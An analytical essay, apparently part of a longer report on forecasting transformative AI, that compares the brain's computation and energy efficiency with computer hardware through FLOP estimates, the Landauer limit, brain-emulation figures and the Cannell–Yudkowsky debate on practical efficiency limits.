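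Two assumptions weaken this check. Meier's split leaves no power for housekeeping or for maintaining the resting voltage, which together use most of the cortex's energy in Lennie's budget. The check also assumes that neurons fire once a second. At Lennie's rate of about once every six seconds, the same calculation would give about six times as much energy per spike.

Merkle counted millimeters traveled by an impulse, and Meier counted spikes and transmissions. Converting any of these to FLOP requires the same judgment Carlsmith had to make about how much arithmetic a spike at a synapse represents. Meier's 10¹⁵ transmissions a second at 20 watts come to 5×10¹³ per joule, which equals Carlsmith's central figure in FLOP per joule. The two match only if each transmission counts as one FLOP, so Meier's figure doesn't independently confirm Carlsmith's. At 100 FLOP per transmission, the brain would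 be a hundred times more efficient.

Meier's comparison with electronics shows how much the choice of unit matters. By his figures, a transistor uses about 0.5×10⁻¹⁵ joules to switch, a twentieth of what a synapse uses to transmit, so silicon is more efficient per event. But simulating one synaptic transmission on a conventional computer takes many orders of magnitude more energy than a synapse uses, because it requires a great many switching events.

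### Assuming the answer

Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that anyone who assumes a number of operations per second for the brain, then calculates an energy requirement from it, can get any answer they want. He was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times as much power as the brain. Krauss expected that closing this gap would take 40 doublings in computer efficiency, or about 120 years.

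Krauss hadn't stated how many operations the brain performs, so Sandberg worked backward from the power figure. Computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would support 4×10²⁰ operations a second, more than most published estimates for the brain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second would lower the power to 25 megawatts. Closing the gap would then take only 21 doublings, or about 64 years at Krauss's own pace. Sandberg also mentions people who think the relevant quantity is the information passing through conscious thought, perhaps 40 bits a second. At one operation per bit, the same computers could process that using a millionth of a watt.

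The brain's estimated efficiency changes just as easily, depending on how much computation we assume it performs. At 20 watts, each FLOP takes 2×10⁻¹² joules if the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, and 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules if it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Such differences arise even for a single neuron, depending on how much detail the model includes. The 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of sodium, potassium and other ions through the membrane. Simulating one millisecond of it takes about 1,200 FLOP, according to the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. His own model has two equations, one for the voltage and one for how the neuron recovers after a spike. It leaves out the ion channels but can reproduce many of the same firing patterns, and by his estimate it takes 13 FLOP per millisecond.

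An average neuron's share of the brain's 20 watts is 2×10⁻¹³ joules per millisecond. Dividing the FLOP needed to simulate a neuron for a millisecond by that energy gives about 6×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with the Hodgkin-Huxley model and 6.5×10¹³ with Izhikevich's. The same neuron seems about 90 times more efficient with the Hodgkin-Huxley model because that model takes more arithmetic to run. In all estimates of this type, the brain appears more efficient the more arithmetic a modeler uses to imitate it.

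The contrast between 13 and 1,200 may be exaggerated. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), Izhikevich's model takes 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond when run coarsely, but hundreds or thousands when run with more accuracy or smaller time steps. It then saves little or no compute compared with Hodgkin-Huxley. A forecaster therefore needs to know how accurately a model has to run, as well as which model to use.

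| How a computer would imitate the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP per joule at 20 watts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A very simple function for each neuron, every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ | 5×10¹¹ |
| One FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹¹ to 5×10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model for each neuron, run coarsely | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 6.5×10¹³ |
| 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹³ to 5×10¹⁵ |
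| A Hodgkin-Huxley model for each neuron | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 6×10¹⁵ |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2×10²¹ | 10²⁰ |

### What brain emulation has added

Recent work on brain emulation hasn't narrowed this range. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They cite a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates for emulating a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Participants in the roadmap's workshop found three levels of detail most plausible, and these would require 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' collection of estimates, *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

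Zanichelli and colleagues add two worked scenarios. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken for short periods. They conclude that emulating a human brain would take a large cluster of AI chips, but no larger than some that already exist. Their example is xAI's Colossus, which had a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Both scenarios leave out glia and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and neither emulation could form new long-term memories, so neither scenario is an upper bound.

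If an emulation did need 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the brain's efficiency would be 5×10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of this gap could come from how the two estimates count operations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the compute needed for simulations that advance in fixed time steps, whereas Carlsmith counts FLOP at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even if most of them changed nothing.

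An emulation also has to do more than transformative AI does. Zanichelli and colleagues define it as a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs, while the biological anchors require only a system that can do the tasks. Emulation figures suit forecasts of when someone could emulate a brain, but they would probably greatly overstate the compute needed for AI built by other means.

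Their more useful finding for energy comparisons may be that large brain simulations tend to run short of memory, or of the capacity to move data between chips, before they run out of FLOP/s. Peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. AI Impacts has tried measuring the brain by its communication instead. It estimated how many signals pass along the brain's connections each second and converted that to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in a few computers. The result, which Carlsmith reports but did not vet, is about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5×10¹⁴ to 1.5×10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. That is at least ten times his central figure.

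Because there are so many estimates, a forecaster can easily take the brain's FLOP/s from one source and its FLOP per joule from another. Dividing the first by the second should give about 20 watts, the brain's actual power use. Mismatched figures can fail this check. For example, dividing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 6×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule gives less than 0.2 watts.

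## Using thermodynamics to cap the brain's computation

The Landauer limit caps the number of bits the brain can erase each second. This gives an upper bound on the brain's computation that depends much less on how researchers model neurons. Most of the disagreement is about how to convert the cap on bit erasures into a limit on FLOP/s.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit of computer memory is either 0 or 1. To erase a bit, the computer sets it to 0, whatever it was before. This reduces two possible states to one, so nobody who inspects the memory afterward can tell which state the bit was in.

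At the level of atoms, the laws of physics never turn two different states of the computer and its surroundings into the same one. If the memory is now the same in both cases, something else must differ. In practice, that is the motion of atoms in the surroundings, which now have twice as many possible states.

Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible states, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling the number of states therefore adds k ln 2 of entropy. Adding entropy to the surroundings takes energy, because atoms with more energy can move in more ways, and the absolute temperature T is the exchange rate between the two. Erasing a bit must therefore release heat of at least

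E = kT ln 2

Rolf Landauer published this principle in 1961. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, considers it little more than a restatement of what temperature means, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*. The simple formula assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely and that all the heat goes into surroundings at one temperature. David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general version in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*. In that version, the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy, so a bit that is nearly always 0 takes less energy to erase.

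Experiments support Landauer's principle. According to Physics World's account of the first verification, a device can approach the limit only by erasing very slowly. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2025) later extended the tests to quantum systems of many particles in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*. In the review *Landauer principle and thermodynamics of computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues note that practical devices release much more heat than the limit.

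Operations that don't merge states are exempt. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output. An AND gate does merge states. It outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 loses the information about which of the three pairs produced it.

In principle, a computer can perform any computation reversibly if it keeps enough information to undo each step. For multiplication, it can save one of the two inputs. These saved numbers accumulate, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the computation backward to clear them. Riedel estimates that one such method makes the computation two to three times slower. A reversible computer would still lose energy to electrical resistance and other imperfections, but Landauer's principle sets no minimum for those losses.

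### Dividing the limit into 20 watts

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing 20 watts by this gives about 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second. Body temperature applies even on a cold day because the brain has to shed its heat through the blood and skull.

Sandberg does the same division with 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules, which is too low by a factof of about 2.3, and gets a limit of 1.6×10²² erasures per second. The error is small for such a loose ceiling, but it affects one of his comparisons. Shared among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, his limit allows 20 million erasures per synapse per second. That is 17 times the FLOP/s of a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation, and he concludes that synapses are fairly efficient. The correct constant reduces the ratio to about 7, which would make synapses look even more efficient. But the comparison assumes that every synapse does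 the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation, and Sandberg adds that Izhikevich's model, which needs far less computation, may be enough.

The calculation gives a high limit because it assumes that all 20 watts go to erasing bits, each with the least energy possible. Levy and Calvert's figure of 0.1 watts for cortical computation would lower the limit to about 3×10¹⁹ bit erasures per second, but a forecaster who wants a ceiling should use the whole 20 watts.

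### From erasures to FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls this approach the limit method. Converting the limit on bit erasures into a limit on FLOP would be easy if the brain performed standard FLOP. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the computer saves an input. At eight erasures per operation, the brain could perform at most about 9×10²⁰ such operations a second. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps, which would lower the limit further.

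But the conversion can fail if the brain does nothing resembling a FLOP. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge if the old one is made of bricks, but if the old one is made of steel, we can't infer from the mortar how many bricks the new one needs.

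To convert erasures to FLOP/s, a forecaster must therefore also assume that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation contributes. If both assumptions hold on average, 7×10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Some arguments for these premises are about algorithms. Human-written software constantly erases bits. Perception also seems to require throwing information away. When a rock flies toward someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, added that computers don't usually do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. He expected roughly one erasure per operation.

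These arguments describe how computation usually works, but reversible computing shows that it doesn't have to work that way. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, therefore denied that the energy needed to erase information could by itself limit the FLOP/s required. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he gives the example of a brain whose proteins directly multiply matrices, the main operation in deep learning. Landauer's principle would allow the proteins to do this with almost no energy if the multiplications were reversible, and reversible multiplications are just as useful for deep learning. If evolution had found such a mechanism early, brains might have relied on it from the start.

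Carlsmith finds the arguments about hardware stronger. A reversible algorithm saves energy only on hardware that wastes almost none, and the brain's known hardware wastes a great deal. In Attwell and Laughlin's budget, a spike and its effects use about 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ joules, enough to erase 37 billion bits at the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT per bit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that a synapse needs about 10⁵ kT to transmit one bit and about 5×10⁶ kT to learn one.

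The physical causes of this waste would be hard to avoid in a brain. Neurons are warm and noisy, so a signal has to be large to stand out, and Kaplan pointed out that overpowering noise in this way always produces waste heat. Michael Frank, a reversible computing researcher at Sandia National Laboratory, compared the brain with the devices his field is trying to build, which would use inertia to carry signals with very little loss (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*). The brain instead relies on diffusion, the random drift of molecules, which has no inertia to exploit and always increases entropy.

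Christiano preferred to start from ATP. He was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as engineers get from one FLOP. Each ATP molecule takes 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules of glucose to make, so the brain's 20 watts supplies about 10²⁰ molecules a second. If he is right, about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's useful computing.

| What one FLOP takes | Most FLOP/s possible on 20 watts |
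| --- | --- |
| One bit erasure | 7×10²¹ |
| Eight erasures, the minimum for an ordinary 8-bit operation | 9×10²⁰ |
| One ATP molecule | 10²⁰ |
| 512 erasures, for multiplying 8-bit numbers in an efficient digital circuit | 10¹⁹ |
| Ten ATP molecules | 10¹⁹ |
| 3,000 erasures, one for each transistor in a typical 8-bit multiplier | 2×10¹⁸ |

Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, partly because its best support has little to do with Landauer's principle. If the argument is that neurons waste energy, kT ln 2 has no special significance, and the energy in ten ATP molecules would do as well. The hardware arguments also cover only the mechanisms biologists know about. An efficient process could be doing useful work undetected, although it would have to be unlike almost every known process in the brain.

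### Where the physicists agreed and differed

Carlsmith rounded the ceiling up to 10²² and presented the argument to Riedel, Kaplan, Wolpert and Frank. None of them rejected it as a limit on bit erasures, but their confidence in it varied. Riedel was very convinced, and Frank thought it reasonable.

Wolpert accepted this argument only as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, good enough for a popular science magazine but not for a physics journal. Landauer's principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, but the brain constantly takes in new information while it computes, so its total entropy hardly changes. Its parts are also neither independent of each other nor all in contact with the same surroundings. Wolpert thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. Still, he said that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10²² FLOP/s has to respond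 to the rough version.

On the conversion to FLOP/s, Riedel thought it very unlikely that reproducing the brain's work would take more than one FLOP per erasure, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's kind of computation with modest overhead. He would have been fairly shocked if that were false. Kaplan agreed about the conversion, but thought the true figure was so far below the ceiling that Landauer's principle was barely relevant. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Neurons would have to do vast amounts of hidden internal computing to approach the ceiling. He doubted that they do, because neurons are so similar across species, including animals that have very few of them.

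Frank declined to estimate the FLOP/s needed. He thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible, such as chemical reactions near equilibrium or the slow changes involved in learning. These could do useful work for less than kT per operation, in which case counting erasures would miss them. He guessed that they would make only a small difference to the computation needed, but he wasn't confident.

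Wolpert and Riedel also disagreed about reversible computing. Wolpert argued that it saves no energy in the end, because a computer has to erase its intermediate results and its old input before it can be used again. Riedel replied to this kind of objection that the intermediate results usually take up far more memory than the input and output. Riedel seems to be right, since running the computation backward clears the intermediate results without erasing them. The disagreement matters little for the brain, though, because neither expected neurons to be anywhere near reversible.

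The best biological evidence for caution may come from the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins. A paper Wolpert co-wrote found that the ribosome's computation is only about a hundred times less efficient than Landauer's bound, so biology can get close to the limit in at least one process. Wolpert expected neurons to be much less efficient, but said he didn't know.

These are informed guesses from a few people. Carlsmith warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and may have leaned toward lower estimates. Their agreement is good evidence for the ceiling on erasures, which rests on well-tested physics, but weaker evidence for the conversion to FLOP/s.

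### What the ceiling does to a forecast

The limit method suggests that a system as capable as the brain is unlikely to need far more than about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain's tasks therefore probably don't require the level of detail behind the highest brain-emulation estimates, such as the 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap associates with more detailed simulations. Those figures could still be right for simulating the biology itself, because imitating a physical process on a chip can take many more FLOP than the number of bits the process erases. Wolpert raised the same point about emulating the brain's chemistry in silicon.

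The thermodynamic cap has little effect on the middle of a forecaster's range. Carlsmith gives probabilities for one kind of brain model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse.

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

If the probability within each band is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ruling out everything above 10²¹ lowers the median by only about a third. The drop would be larger for a forecaster who started with more weight on very high figures. But the forecaster still has to rely on models of neurons to choose between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

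The ceiling also does not cap the computation needed for training. In Cotra's formula, it limits F, the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, but not the horizon or the number of rounds of feedback. Her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors use the same F yet differ by seven orders of magnitude. A thermodynamic limit on learning would have to start from the energy used over a lifetime, or over evolution, instead of the brain's 20 watts.

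The ceiling doesn't limit what AI can do either, since developers can give a machine more than 20 watts. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses Landauer's principle to show that physics doesn't rule out an ordinary device with the brain's computing power, rather than to cap the brain's computation. It assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits. For 32-bit numbers at room temperature, the minimum power would be about 1 to 5 milliwatts.

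### How much information the brain loses

Sandberg also estimated how many bits the brain actually loses. In a chaotic network of neurons, small differences in state grow over time. If an observer knows the network's state only roughly, the range of states it might be in keeps expanding, and the observer loses one bit of information each time that range doubles. The rate of loss is called the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, and researchers can calculate it by adding up the rates at which small differences grow in every direction where they grow.

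Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found that simulated networks of thousands of simple neurons, each with about 100 inputs on average, lose around one bit of information per spike per neuron. Sandberg multiplied this by 100 billion neurons firing once a second and got 10¹¹ bits per second for the whole brain. At the Landauer limit, losing bits at that rate takes 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts (Sandberg's low constant gives 1.3×10⁻¹⁰). The brain uses 20 watts, about eleven orders of magnitude more than this minimum.

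The one-bit figure depends on the neuron model. Monteforte and Wolf used theta neurons, which include the instability that sets off a spike. Earlier studies of the simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neuron found networks in which small differences shrink, and the same method would give a loss of zero for those networks. The figure is also only a proxy for erasure, because it measures how quickly the future becomes unpredictable, while Landauer's principle concerns how quickly different pasts become indistinguishable. The two rates match if the network can hold only a fixed number of bits, so that each new bit displaces an old one. Sandberg himself calls the result a very weak bound.

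His two calculations differ so much because they count different things. Dividing 20 watts by kT ln 2 gives the number of bits the brain could erase per second if each erasure used the least energy physics allows. The estimate from neural dynamics instead counts each spike as one irreversible yes-or-no decision, however much energy it uses. At 10¹¹ spikes a second, the brain's 20 watts come to 2×10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, or 67 billion times the Landauer limit, which accounts for the entire gap of eleven orders of magnitude. A spike uses so much energy because, even with the corrected sodium figure, more than 300 million ions enter the neuron to send what may amount to a single bit.

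The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as a bit. If each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses transmitted once a second and each transmission counted as one bit, the gap would shrink from eleven orders of magnitude to seven. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 6.24×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that each FLOP erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. It estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. That result depends on the assumed FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same formula gives a minimum of 0.4 milliwatts, and the brain uses nearly 8,000 times that.

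## Whether the brain is near the practical limit of efficient computing

No useful computer comes close to the Landauer limit, so forecasters estimating how far chips can improve also need a practical limit, meaning the best efficiency engineers could reach with devices they know how to build. The closer the brain is to this practical limit, the less chips can improve after they match the brain's efficiency.

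The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that computing could be far more efficient than it is in the brain. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite before they can fire again. He also expects the brain's software to be less than 1% efficient, because general intelligence evolved far more recently than the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be almost 100% efficient but which evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to improve.

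Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He thinks the brain's energy efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of the best that a fast, reliable and irreversible device could achieve. He argues that any such device has to use far more energy than the Landauer minimum, and that its wiring adds more.

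These claims are about different limits, so both could be true. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Wolpert divides the energy a computation uses into the Landauer cost and the extra energy the machine wastes through physically irreversible steps. Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree mainly about how much of that extra energy engineers could ever save.

### Cannell's model

Cannell starts with reliability. A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between 0 and 1, or the random motion of its atoms will flip the bit. If the barrier has energy E, the chance of an error each time the device switches is about

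α = e^(−E/kT)

At the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2, thermal noise gives a bit a 50% chance of error, so the bit is useless. At room temperature, the chance of error falls to about 2% at 0.1 electronvolts (eV) and about 2 in 10¹⁷ at 1 eV (1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is roughly 55 times the Landauer minimum.

Even 1 eV may not be enough for a reliable chip. At that energy, a GPU with 10¹⁰ transistors, half of them switching a billion times a second, would make about 80 errors a second. Cannell says two a month, but he uses an error rate of 10⁻²⁵, which the formula gives only at about 1.5 eV. Correcting this strengthens his case slightly, because it means reliable bits need more energy.

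Next, he treats every computer as made of tiles, the smallest possible parts. For electronic devices, a tile is about one nanometer across, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Some tiles compute, and others form wires. Each tile in a wire copies the bit from the tile before it, which uses up the energy of one bit. At 1 eV per nanometer, sending a bit takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometer, or 100 femtojoules per millimeter (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At 0.1 eV, with error correction to make up for the weaker signal, it takes about 10 femtojoules per millimeter. Cannell found that the wires in real chips use about this much.

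To apply the model to the brain, Cannell puts the total length of its axons and dendrites at 10⁹ meters, or 10¹⁸ nanometers, and assumes that they carry an average of 10 bits a second. The least power that the wiring could use is then

10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nm = 1 watt

or 0.1 watts for the less reliable signals. The data rate looks too high, though. Cannell also assumes that each synapse is active about 0.5 times a second, so every spike would have to carry 20 bits. At two bits per spike, even reliable signals would need only 0.1 watts.

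Synapses also use energy. Cannell treats each transmission as an analog multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength, in which the size of a current represents the result. A current of N ions varies randomly by about √N, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many ions. β bits require about 2^(2β) ions, or about 65,000 for 8 bits. At 0.1 eV per ion, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second use 0.1 to 1 watt.

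Wiring and synapses together need between 0.2 and 2 watts, or 1% to 10% of the brain's 20 watts. Cannell favors the upper end.

The same wire energy makes a brain-sized network hard to run on a conventional chip. A large GPU keeps most of a network's parameters in memory about 3 centimeters away. Reading 10¹⁵ bits over that distance takes 3,000 joules, so a network that did this 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each synapse's strength in the synapse itself, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than synapses. GPUs can make up some of the difference by fetching each parameter once and using it for many copies of the network. Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on a kilowatt each or less.

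### What all the ions are for

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, because the analysis impressed him but he felt unable to judge it. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit when sending one spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must then pump back.

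Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. It stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning, and an analog device needs many ions to do this precisely. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the brain needs 10,000 molecules for it. Riedel's view is closer to Yudkowsky's. He told Open Philanthropy that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

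The size of the gap depends on what one operation is assumed to involve. The table varies only that assumption and keeps the brain at 20 watts and 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| What each operation has to do | Least power needed | Brain's power divided by this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 microwatts | 7 million |
| Erase eight bits at the Landauer limit | 24 microwatts | 840,000 |
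| Erase 3,000 bits at the Landauer limit, as in a typical 8-bit digital multiplier | 9 milliwatts | 2,200 |
| Erase the same 3,000 bits at 1 eV each | 0.5 watts | 40 |
| Multiply to 8-bit precision in analog, with wiring, at the upper end of Cannell's range | 2 watts | 10 |

Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is close to the figure in the eight-bit row. Cannell's factor of ten is lower mostly because he assumes that a synapse does the work of a whole multiplier and that each bit takes 1 eV.

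The first assumption seems to overstate how precisely synapses compute. In Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget, only a quarter of the synapses that a spike reaches release glutamate. A synapse that fails to release it three times out of four can't be delivering an accurate 8-bit product each time, however precisely it stores its strength. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus at about five bits. Five bits would take about 1,000 ions instead of 65,000, which lowers the minimum energy by a factor of 64. He replies that precision varies between synapses, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy.

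### Whether wires have to use so much energy

Cannell's figure for wires drew the most detailed criticism. A commenter called spxtr checked it against a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 meters long. In the calculation, reprinted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a 1-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts to heat along the cable, which can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10.

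Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) why wires on chips do so much worse than this. A wire stores charge like a capacitor, and the energy lost in charging it rises with the square of the voltage. About 0.7 millivolts would make a signal stand out from the noise in the wire. But the transistor at the far end needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers run the wire at 500 millivolts too. This is about 700 times the voltage needed to overcome the noise, so it takes about 500,000 times the energy.

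Byrnes's formula also gives the actual loss. A millimeter of wire has a capacitance of about 9×10⁻¹⁴ farads, and on average its voltage has to change for every second bit. The energy per bit is therefore

½ × 9×10⁻¹⁴ farads × (0.5 volts)² = 1.1×10⁻¹⁴ joules

or 11 femtojoules. Cannell had taken the match between his model and real chips as strong evidence for the model. Ordinary circuit theory predicts the same number without any tiles, so the match can't decide between them.

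The tile idea comes from papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. One commenter on Byrnes's post checked them and found that they describe a chip with switches and wires packed as tightly as physically possible. In that setting, the energy per tile is the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several other switches, not to move a signal along a wire. For long wires, the papers use the same standard formula as Byrnes.

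Cannell then said he regretted the word "fundamental." He now describes a trade-off in which a wire can use much less energy per bit if it is much thicker, like the coaxial cable, or much slower. He still thinks the trade-off is a hard one, because axons and copper wires use about the same energy per bit over a given distance despite their different origins. The energy budgets support his numbers. With the corrected sodium figure, a spike in a thin rodent axon uses about 4×10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometer, or 2.5 eV. But an axon is also a capacitor that has to charge to about a tenth of a volt, which may be enough to explain the resemblance.

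Byrnes lists several ways to build better wires, including tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor, and mechanical switches that work at around a millivolt. Some exist as laboratory prototypes, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. Light can carry signals with very little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times the size of Cannell's tiles, and Byrnes knows of no plan for replacing most of a chip's wiring with it. Byrnes has the stronger argument about physics, but he and Cannell have similar expectations for chips over the next decade or so.

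### Reversible computing and cooling

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed the rest of the model. Holding a bit securely takes a high energy barrier, but a device can in principle recover all of that energy above kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. A computer also doesn't have to multiply in analog. DaemonicSigil puts the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Bits can also in principle be moved without using energy, as when a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance.

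Cannell replied that conventional computers do lose all the energy in each bit, as brains do, and that 0.32 eV leaves out the multiplier's internal steps and wiring. He had meant his limits to apply only to conventional computers, and he accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and had sometimes forgotten to.

The qualification matters because a machine that recovered most of its energy would be a reversible computer, and Cannell doubts that reversible computers will be practical. They have to keep their intermediate results, and they don't clear errors at every step as ordinary computers do. The errors build up until the machine corrects them, which requires erasing bits. Cannell also describes the field as little more than Michael Frank and some graduate students. Gietelink Oldenziel initially agreed with Cannell on this and found the appeal to exotic computers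 unconvincing.

Leaving out reversible computers is reasonable in a forecast of the next ten or twenty years. It is harder to justify in an argument about what a superhuman AI could eventually design, and Cannell has used his result in such an argument against Yudkowsky. Some of DaemonicSigil's readers raised this objection.

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy, but Cannell argues that evolution didn't shrink the brain because it would overheat. Using the formula for a body that loses heat only by radiation, he calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, at the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But blood carries heat out of the brain, and fluids or fans carry it out of machines. Cannell's figure for a GPU is nearly a million watts per square meter, which by the same formula would put its surface at about 2,000 kelvin, while real GPUs run at well under 400.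 Heat does constrain design, and is one reason chips are flat, but the radiation formula doesn't give the limit for a brain or chip that is cooled in other ways.

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. Cooling could still help by making superconducting wires possible. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, while Cannell considers them impractical for the foreseeable future.

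In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel, by his own account a layman, awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil for advancing the debate. Erdil had been the first to suggest testing the model on a cable. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective but now called himself "much more skeptical." He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but that many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers still held.

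### How much the limit matters to a forecast

The practical limit affects the supply side of a forecast because it determines how long chips can keep getting more efficient. Cannell reasons that if the limit were six orders of magnitude beyond the brain's efficiency, hardware could improve for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and an AI that sped up research might greatly shorten that period. If the brain is already near the limit, chips will have little room to improve once they match it, and he expects a slower transition.

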